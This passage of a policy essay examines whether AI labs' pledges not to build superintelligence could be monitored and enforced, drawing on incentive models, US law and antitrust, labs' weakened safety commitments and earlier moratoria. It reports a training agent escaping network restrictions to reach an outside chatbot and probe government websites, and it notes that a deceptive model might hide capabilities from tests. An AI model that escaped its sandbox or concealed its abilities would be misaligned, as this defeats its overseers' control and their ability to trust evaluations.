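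Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment that would tempt either side to strike. Amodei's report that progress had sped up drastically since the summer of 2026 makes this expectation less reliable than when Mazarr published it in February. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the country more resilient instead of trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

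These plans would let development continue and could make it harder to stop later. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's AI programmes while hiding, dispersing and hardening American AI infrastructure. Hidden and dispersed data centres would be safer from attack, but harder for inspectors to find if the two governments ever agreed to a ban.

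## Why a promise not to build is hard to enforce

A company deciding whether to keep a pledge weighs what it might gain against what it might lose, much as a government does when deciding whether to defy a threat of sabotage. But the company's main uncertainty is whether anyone would notice a breach.

### When keeping a pledge pays

Let K be what a developer gets from keeping its pledge, and D what it gets from breaking the pledge unseen. With probability p somebody catches it, and it then loses the gain and pays a penalty L. On average, breaking the pledge is worth (1 − p) × D − p × L. Keeping it pays when K is at least that much, which means

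p ≥ (D − K) ÷ (D + L).

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 10 and K is 4, though nobody has measured either. If there is no penalty beyond losing the gain, the chance of detection must be at least 60%. A penalty (L) of 2 lowers that to 50%, and a penalty of 50 lowers it to 10%. A small penalty therefore does little, but a very large one can make up for weak inspections. The prison terms in the American and British bills are attempts to make L large.

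A large penalty might discourage even honest developers from signing the pledge. If inspectors had a 2% chance of wrongly finding an honest developer guilty, a penalty of 50 would reduce the value of keeping the pledge from 4 to about 2.9. Financial penalties are also limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

The formula also assumes that inspectors act early enough to take the gain away. If they arrive after the developer has used a forbidden model to build better ones, the developer may keep D and lose only L. The condition is then p ≥ (D − K) ÷ L. With a penalty of 2, even certain detection would not be enough, and with a penalty of 50, the required chance of detection is 12%. If the developer already controlled a superintelligence, there might be nobody able to enforce the penalty.

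Raising K, the value of keeping the pledge, also helps. With no penalty, an increase from 4 to 7 would lower the required chance of detection from 60% to 30%. Governments could raise K by, for example, buying only from companies that keep their pledges. But D, the value of breaking the pledge undetected, may look enormous to an executive. In July 2026, Axios put the share of the stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40%.

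### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

K depends on what the other developers do. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each developer would rather cheat even if everyone else kept the pledge, so D is larger than K.

In an assurance game, each party prefers to cooperate if the others do, and to defect if they don't. The traditional example is a group of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a hare, but a hunter who expects another to leave will go after a hare.

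A developer who believes that a superintelligence would kill its builder along with everyone else is in an assurance game. For this developer D is below K, so the right-hand side of the formula is negative (as long as D + L is positive), and the pledge is worth keeping even if nobody monitors it, provided the others keep theirs. If a rival is going to build a superintelligence anyway, the developer expects to die whether or not it holds back, and it may be tempted to gamble that its own version would turn out better. Evidence that its rivals are keeping their pledges therefore matters more to this developer than the threat of punishment.

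Most developers are less certain than that. Suppose that a working superintelligence is worth 10 to its builder, a catastrophe is worth −100, and the builder thinks a catastrophe has probability r. D, the value of building one unseen, is then 10 − 110r. With K at 4, D falls below K once r is higher than about 5.5%. A developer who puts the risk at 2% has a D of 7.8 and will cheat if it can get away with it, while one who puts it at 10% has a D of −1 and won't. The two could want the same things and differ only in their estimate of the risk. Evidence that convinced the first developer that the risk was higher than about 5.5% would therefore reduce the need for inspection.

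*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep building. Such a lab may sincerely think superintelligence is dangerous, but it continues because it fears a rival's version more than its own.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled how much safety competing teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

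A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. When none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1. Doubling the number of teams can therefore halve each team's precautions.

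They also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A race to build superintelligence becomes more dangerous when there are more teams and, more surprisingly, when everyone knows who is ahead. The leading team then limits its precautions to what its lead allows, so it takes few if a rival is close behind. A close rival is more likely when there are more teams.

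Both results have exceptions. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of many teams is rarely weak. For example, with the importance of skill (μ) at 6 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's skill can be safer than teams that know only their own.

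The model's finding that knowledge can increase danger concerns knowledge of who is ahead, among teams that have made no agreement anyone could check. An inspector's report that a lab has stopped provides a different kind of information. Inspectors might still do harm if their reports revealed how close each lab was to the frontier, so there is reason to publish little beyond whether a lab has complied. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can damage the trust an agreement needs. They suggest merging teams, reducing enmity, and considering agreements that would let teams escape the model's equilibrium.

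In this model, no team can decline to build the AI, so one of them always does. The model therefore shows how strong the pressure to break a pledge might be, but not whether teams would keep one. In 2013, its creators thought real researchers effectively didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs now publish test results for each new AI model, so the last row of the table is probably closer to the present situation.

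### The weakest signatory

A pledge not to build superintelligence fails if one signatory builds it. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of keeping their word, the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the 95% applies to a single year, the chance that all ten keep their word for three years is about 21%. For a 95% chance that all ten keep the pledge, each would need about a 99.5% chance of keeping it.

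A smaller group is more likely to comply in full. With six signatories, the number of companies in the White House accord, the chance that all comply is about 74%. This favours an agreement among the few leading developers, as long as other developers are far behind.

Doubt about even one member can also lead others to break the pledge. In the earlier example, a lab that fears superintelligence would stop if its rival was more likely than not to stop. If it has nine rivals and all of them must stop, it has to think each is at least 93% likely to comply. At 95% each, the chance that all nine comply is 63%, so the lab would stop. At 90% each, the chance is 39%, so it would continue.

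In practice, the ten companies' decisions would be correlated. If a single event, such as a scientific breakthrough or a change of president, could lead them all to break their word, the chance that all ten comply would be higher than 60%, though no higher than 95%. The breaches would not be random either, because the signatory with the lowest estimate of the danger has the most to gain from cheating. A larger pact is more likely to include someone unusually optimistic.

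### What counts as a breach

Inspectors may find suspicious activity but be unable to prove that it broke the rules. If they notice 80% of breaches but can prove only half of those, p is 40%, which is too low in the example above even with a penalty of 2. How often they can prove a breach depends heavily on how the pledge defines one.

*What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, a blog post by tsvibt (2024), asks how a law could define artificial general intelligence (AGI), or "trying to write" one. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The most natural legal definition describes the outcome to be avoided, such as an AI that could cause human extinction. Defining these terms is the first example in the post's search for problems that would be fatal to a ban.

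*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) argues that a ban cannot be defined by the outcome it is meant to prevent, because nobody can apply the definition until the harm has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce the law. Ordinary law tolerates vague definitions because society can survive a court's mistakes, even serious ones such as confusing murder with manslaughter.

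The lawyer would instead ban specific precursors and hold developers strictly liable for them, regardless of intent. European data protection law already works somewhat like this, since regulators can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data. The lawyer's main models are nuclear thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

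These thresholds are less like bans than the lawyer implies. Nuclear inspectors use the figures for plutonium and uranium to decide how much missing material would matter, and the missile figures come from an informal arrangement on exports. Still, two inspectors from rival countries who weigh the same plutonium with the right instruments should get the same answer.

For AI, the closest equivalent is an input such as the number of FLOP in a training run. Inspectors can check a cap on inputs before the dangerous system exists, but the cap won't always separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. A developer with better methods might build something dangerous below the cap, and a harmless scientific model might exceed it. The lawyer also expects companies to game any cap on computation, as multinationals do with tax rules. The companies' own lawyers would find grey areas that let them do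 most of what the law was meant to prevent without technically breaking it.

The lawyer therefore prefers thresholds based on what a system can do, such as copying itself, acquiring resources or systematically deceiving people. Developers can test for these abilities during training, which is later than an inspector could count chips but still before a catastrophe. But someone has to build a model before testing it, and a model that is good at deception might hide what it can do.

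A pledge can combine these definitions, as MIRI's draft treaty does. The pledge could state its purpose as a promise never to build superintelligence, while inspectors check a training cap and the results of capability tests. The "match or exceed" wording in the Sanders and Casar bill shows how hard it is to set a limit by describing capability in general terms.

### Deception, contracts and shareholders

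The United States could punish some breaches under existing law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. A company that said it had stopped large training runs but secretly continued them would be making a false statement of fact. The commission has also treated broken promises about customers' privacy as deception, and it could try the same argument about a broken safety pledge.

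The Federal Trade Commission would have to show that the pledge mattered to customers, who may care more about what a chatbot can do for them this year. A company that openly withdrew its pledge before starting the forbidden run would probably be safe, because deception law requires it to be truthful about what it is doing but does not forbid the run. The commission also generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under Section 5. It can obtain an order, and the company faces fines if it disobeys. In the formula, L therefore starts close to zero.

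The commission's political position makes a case even less likely. In 2026 it issued a policy statement on AI shortly after the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss its members. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) finds that the statement closely follows the Trump administration's AI agenda and that it claims Section 5 could override some state AI laws. An administration that opposes slowing AI down is unlikely to prioritize punishing a company for going too fast.

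Customers can sue AI companies under state consumer law over specific claims about a product they pay for. In *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC*, the plaintiffs say that Anthropic misled subscribers about how much use they would get from the most expensive versions of Claude. The docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California shows that Magistrate Judge Alex Tse dismissed part of the case on 6 November 2026. He let the rest continue because the advertising was "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. But a subscriber who sued over a broken promise not to build superintelligence would have a harder time showing what they had lost.

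Contract law can help enforce a pledge, but only among developers that want to be bound. A public promise by one company is usually not a contract, because nobody has given anything in return. If several companies exchange promises, each can in principle sue the others for breaking them. But the harm that a secret training run did to a competitor would be hard to quantify, and American courts refuse to enforce damages agreed in advance if they are clearly out of proportion to any real loss. An injunction to stop the run would be more useful, provided the other companies found out in time. A court would probably be reluctant to treat the "morally binding" White House accord as a contract.

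Shareholders are a smaller obstacle to a pledge than people sometimes assume. Directors of American companies owe duties of care and loyalty, but courts rarely second-guess a business decision that informed directors made in good faith. A board could almost certainly cancel a training run that it thought might cause a disaster. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This gives the directors more freedom to hold back but does not require them to.

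Once a company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to, securities law can strengthen its pledge. Investors can sue over false statements that affected the share price, and they can claim far larger losses than a subscriber can. But they, too, must show that a statement was false, and American securities law gives considerable protection to forecasts that come with suitable warnings. That protection might cover a statement like Anthropic's in June about slowing down.

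### The antitrust risk of stopping together

A joint pledge puts the companies that keep it at risk of antitrust liability. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are a classic example, and a promise by competing labs not to develop or release certain models looks very much like one.

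Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses when outside tests reveal a dangerous capability and notifies the other developers, who then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on how a pause is designed. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still halts another's work. A formal agreement among the labs carries the most risk. The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective are also evidence that an agreement exists.

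Good intentions may not protect labs from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more generous to a monitored pause, because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not the labs' customers. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

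This lowers K because the liability comes from keeping a joint pledge. If expected legal costs reduced K from 4 to 3, the chance of detection needed to enforce the pledge without a penalty would rise from 60% to 70%.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services brought an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements, not on leaked documents or secret witnesses. Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government would need to grant a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations between labs. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and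 Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the antitrust risk.

The subscribers suing over an alleged agreement to slow AI development argue that a slower pace makes their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Under their theory, Anthropic could postpone its next model by six weeks if it really made that decision alone. A pledge in which each lab stops because the others do would face much greater legal risk. The White House accord seems safer because its signatories agreed to audits and controls but did not agree to produce less.

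Few people in Washington want to grant AI companies an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360 reported the administration's view under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

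Official guidance would be a more modest remedy. The Justice Department and the commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, and many of them welcomed guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is probably true of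 sharing test results, but less so of agreeing not to build something. Guidance also would not bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers.

A bill could protect companies from such plaintiffs. Two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who helped to shape the bill, describes six kinds of risk that it covers. They include a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other risks. After notifying the Justice Department, companies could coordinate delays in developing or releasing models to deal with these risks. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for that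 purpose, and the department could still ask a court to stop the companies.

A temporary pledge not to build superintelligence might well qualify, since its supporters fear loss of control most. A permanent one would be harder to describe as a delay. Congress has not passed the bill, so for now companies that want a joint pledge must accept the legal risk or ask for a law that makes stopping compulsory. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, but also the least likely in the near term.

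## How developers' promises and scientific moratoria have held up

No leading developer has firmly promised never to build superintelligence, so such promises have no track record. The closest evidence comes from the milder promises AI companies have made since 2023 and from older cases in which scientists or governments agreed not to pursue a dangerous technology.

### The White House commitments of 2023

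Seven companies signed the Biden administration's voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their eight promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting the files that contain a trained model, and marking AI-generated images and audio.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split 16 companies' promises to the White House into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then looked for documents published by the end of 2024 that showed each company had met each one. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on about 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

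The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. That figure flatters them, because half the companies made no image or audio models and often passed by default. The other half averaged 84%, which was still better than the average for any other promise. The worst result was for protecting model files. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit only the lower one.)

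A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept a promise. The company may still have kept it, because companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security and had mostly not promised to publish evidence. The study therefore measures how much an outsider could confirm. This is a fair way to judge whether such promises can reassure a rival, though it is harsh as a test of the companies' honesty. The study cannot show whether the promises changed what the companies did. All 16 reported what their models could do, for example, but they would probably have done so anyway to sell the models.

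None of the eight promises required a company to give up a model. They required less sacrifice than a pledge not to build superintelligence would, yet an outsider could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised.

### The Seoul promise not to develop

A second set of promises came closer to a pledge not to build superintelligence. In May 2024, at a summit in South Korea, 16 companies accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework naming the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest passage, in which the signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its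 own thresholds and so decides how strict its promise is.

The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully complied by then. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, shows that 12 of the 20 signatories eventually published a framework. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 2026, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. Publishing a document is one of the easiest promises for a company to keep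 and for outsiders to check, yet two-fifths of the signatories did not keep it.

The published frameworks are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. With such wording, outsiders can rarely say that a company has broken its promise.

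Lawmakers have begun to attach penalties to these documents. Under California's SB-53, a large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

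### How the labs changed their own rules

According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing what competitors do. The institute has its own campaign to promote, but documents from OpenAI and Anthropic support its finding.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that dangerous models need. The new version said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These are sensible limits, but OpenAI would decide for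 itself whether it had met them, and a less careful developer's release could still lead it to loosen its rules.

Anthropic went further. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the first framework of this kind. It listed levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and it committed the company to pause development if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe how the promise weakened in stages:

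- The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe.
- The second version, from October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the capability thresholds without equivalent protection.
- The third version, from 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Many of the stronger safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry.

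Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause after about two years and five months. It kept its existing safeguards and added public safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. The company gave up the pause on the grounds that the danger depends on every developer. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, it argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy also says that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means Anthropic withdrew the promise before competition had forced the choice.

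Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the change to Anthropic's policy but came to see more merit in it. They had never thought a pause likely. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain a promise it will not fulfil, but they worry that other companies will copy the retreat and leave out the new reports. But thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything.

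Both views can be right. It is hard for others to plan around a promise that its maker drops when keeping it looks like a disadvantage, even if dropping it was reasonable. But Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, as OpenAI did with its clause. Monitoring guards against secret breaches, and inspectors would have found none here because both companies weakened their promises openly. A pledge meant to last therefore also needs a rule about who may change it, and that power cannot belong only to the company that made it.

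### Four endorsements and what followed

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published his essay on pacing in the morning. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed working through. None of the three men named a model, a date or a rate of progress in his reply. That night, David Sacks issued his challenge to the labs, adding that if they did not slow down, it would show that they had only wanted regulation that favoured them.

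Developers kept releasing new models. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 dates from September. In late October the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index of model performance. By the end of November customers could also use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

Releasing a model in October is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks, because such a model has usually been in development for months, and a lab can slow its next training run while it sells the results of the last one. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining and its 14-day wait are examples. OpenAI stopped some of its training. In their endorsements, Musk and Hassabis did not say what their companies would hold back.

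Nobody can say how much the labs slowed down, because none of them had published the schedule it would otherwise have followed. A lab that announces a six-week delay may already have been running four weeks late. Although a promise to slow down is easier to keep than a promise to stop, it is harder to check because the slowdown has to be measured against a baseline.

### OpenAI's training pauses

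OpenAI has paused training twice since July, which is the best evidence so far that a developer will halt valuable work without a legal order. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and error, on the company's latest models intended for release. The largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. OpenAI also reported that monitoring, one of its new precautions, used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

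The same statement described a harder test of OpenAI's rules. The company had preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra projects and let others continue under stricter security. It had again interpreted its own rule and decided how far to apply it, though it might reasonably say that the evidence was preliminary and that the stricter security was the safeguard. It also announced that it would revise the framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes as the company's main security document.

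The second pause came in September. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), a Chinese state television report, summarises OpenAI's account of the cause. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside its closed environment. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff stepped in three minutes later, but the training run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI considered this less serious than the summer's incidents.

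On 25 September OpenAI published that account and disclosed that its agents had also behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that, hours later, the company halted development of its latest models. The pause covered training, evaluation, and any use in which the models could operate other software. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future.

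OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, after a pause of about six days. The public learned this on 23 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story published by KSL. By then OpenAI had tightened its security and cut off internet access during frontier training. (The story dates the escape to 2 September, probably a misprint for 20 September.)

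For three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought that its most advanced training was still on hold. Rivals, regulators and journalists had no independent way to check. The published account of when the pause began, what it covered and when it ended comes from OpenAI. On 22 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, which shows that outsiders can get useful access to a frontier lab. But they were there to test its defences and had not been asked to certify that training had stopped.

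Even if perfectly documented, the two pauses would be weak evidence of whether developers would keep a pledge not to build superintelligence. An airline that grounds its planes after an accident shows that it takes safety seriously, but it still intends to fly. OpenAI similarly stopped to fix a fault and then continued towards the same goal.

### Four older moratoria

Scientists and governments have sometimes held back from a technology for longer than that. Four cases from biology and nuclear weapons differ in how many parties could have broken the agreement, what they gave up by holding back, and whether others could detect a breach.

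In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The technique was barely a year old, so probably no more than a few hundred researchers could have done the work, and many of them depended on the same public funders. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed in February 1975 that most of the experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to their risks. Nobody inspected laboratories, and a scientist could easily have hidden a small experiment, but would have gained little from it without publishing. No breach of the moratorium has come to light. The rules that replaced it were followed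 less faithfully once there was a commercial prize. In 1977 the journal *Science* reported that researchers in San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, had used genetic material that the authorities had not yet certified as safe.

The nuclear test moratorium had only three parties, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, which had all stopped testing by early November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They gave up a lot by stopping, since each relied on tests to develop new warheads, though all three kept the weapons they had. Large explosions in the atmosphere were impossible to hide, but instruments could not reliably distinguish small underground ones from earthquakes. The parties also had to decide what counted as a test. American scientists secretly ran experiments with nuclear yields so tiny that they did not consider them tests. France, which had never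 joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, after almost three years, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. Within days it began a series of dozens of explosions, which it must have spent months preparing, and the United States resumed two weeks later.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. Dozens of states joined early on, though few had large programmes to give up. The United States had renounced its own programme in 1969, giving up little military strength because it had nuclear weapons. The convention provided for no inspections, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from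 a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no firm evidence until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992. Some of those who worked on it later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

The norm against heritable gene editing, meaning changes to an embryo that its descendants would inherit, had the most potential violators, since thousands of laboratories had the necessary tools by 2015. That year the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead before scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". Most researchers gave up very little by holding back, because other methods already let most couples avoid passing on a genetic disease, but whoever went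 first could expect to be famous. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A few foreign scientists had known of his plans, and none had warned the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm survived in the sense that researchers around the world condemned him and did not rush to follow.

### How far the comparison reaches

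Four famous cases cannot give a success rate, but they are evidence against some simple theories of why pledges hold. Having few parties is not enough, since the moratorium with three parties collapsed and the one with hundreds of potential violators held. Having little to gain from breaking a pledge is not enough either. Germ weapons were worth little to a state with nuclear missiles, but the Soviet Union built them anyway, partly because it did not believe that the United States had stopped.

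How visible a breach was made the clearest difference, mainly to how soon other countries found out. The world learned of the Soviet nuclear tests immediately, but proof of the germ weapons took well over a decade to emerge. Even the immediate discovery of the tests left the United States able only to resume its own, and Soviet preparations had already given the Soviet Union a head start. This suggests that inspectors checking a pledge on AI should look for preparations, such as a new cluster of chips, as well as for the forbidden training run.

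The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most encouraging case but the least like AI. Its signatories asked for a pause of months, until they had agreed on precautions, and most of them had no investors to answer to. They also had to publish their discoveries to get credit for them, whereas a developer that built a more capable model could profit from it without telling anyone, by using it to write software or design the next model. The insulin case is closer to the position of today's AI labs, because a commercial race was under way and the researchers broke a rule that was already in force.

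The nuclear test moratorium is probably the best match for an agreement among frontier developers. A few powerful rivals with a great deal at stake took part, while a holdout kept testing. Large training runs and large explosions are both hard to hide, but a nuclear explosion is recognizable as one, whereas outsiders may be unable to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary business. In that respect AI is closer to biological weapons, where the same equipment served both legal and banned purposes.

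The older commitments could also be broken without global catastrophe. The gene-editing norm could hold after He Jiankui broke it because the harm he did was limited to a few children, and the world survived the resumption of nuclear testing and the Soviet germ programme. MIRI's researchers fear that a single defector could be enough to cause a catastrophe with AI. If so, a pledge not to build superintelligence could fail even with a record of compliance that would count as a success in biology.

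## Whether AI chips can be found and followed

Anyone planning a forbidden training run has to gather chips first. If inspectors knew where the world's AI chips were, a missing batch or an unexplained new cluster would give them an early warning. They would still have to find out what the chips were computing, but they need to know a data centre exists before they can inspect it.

### From the designer to the data centre

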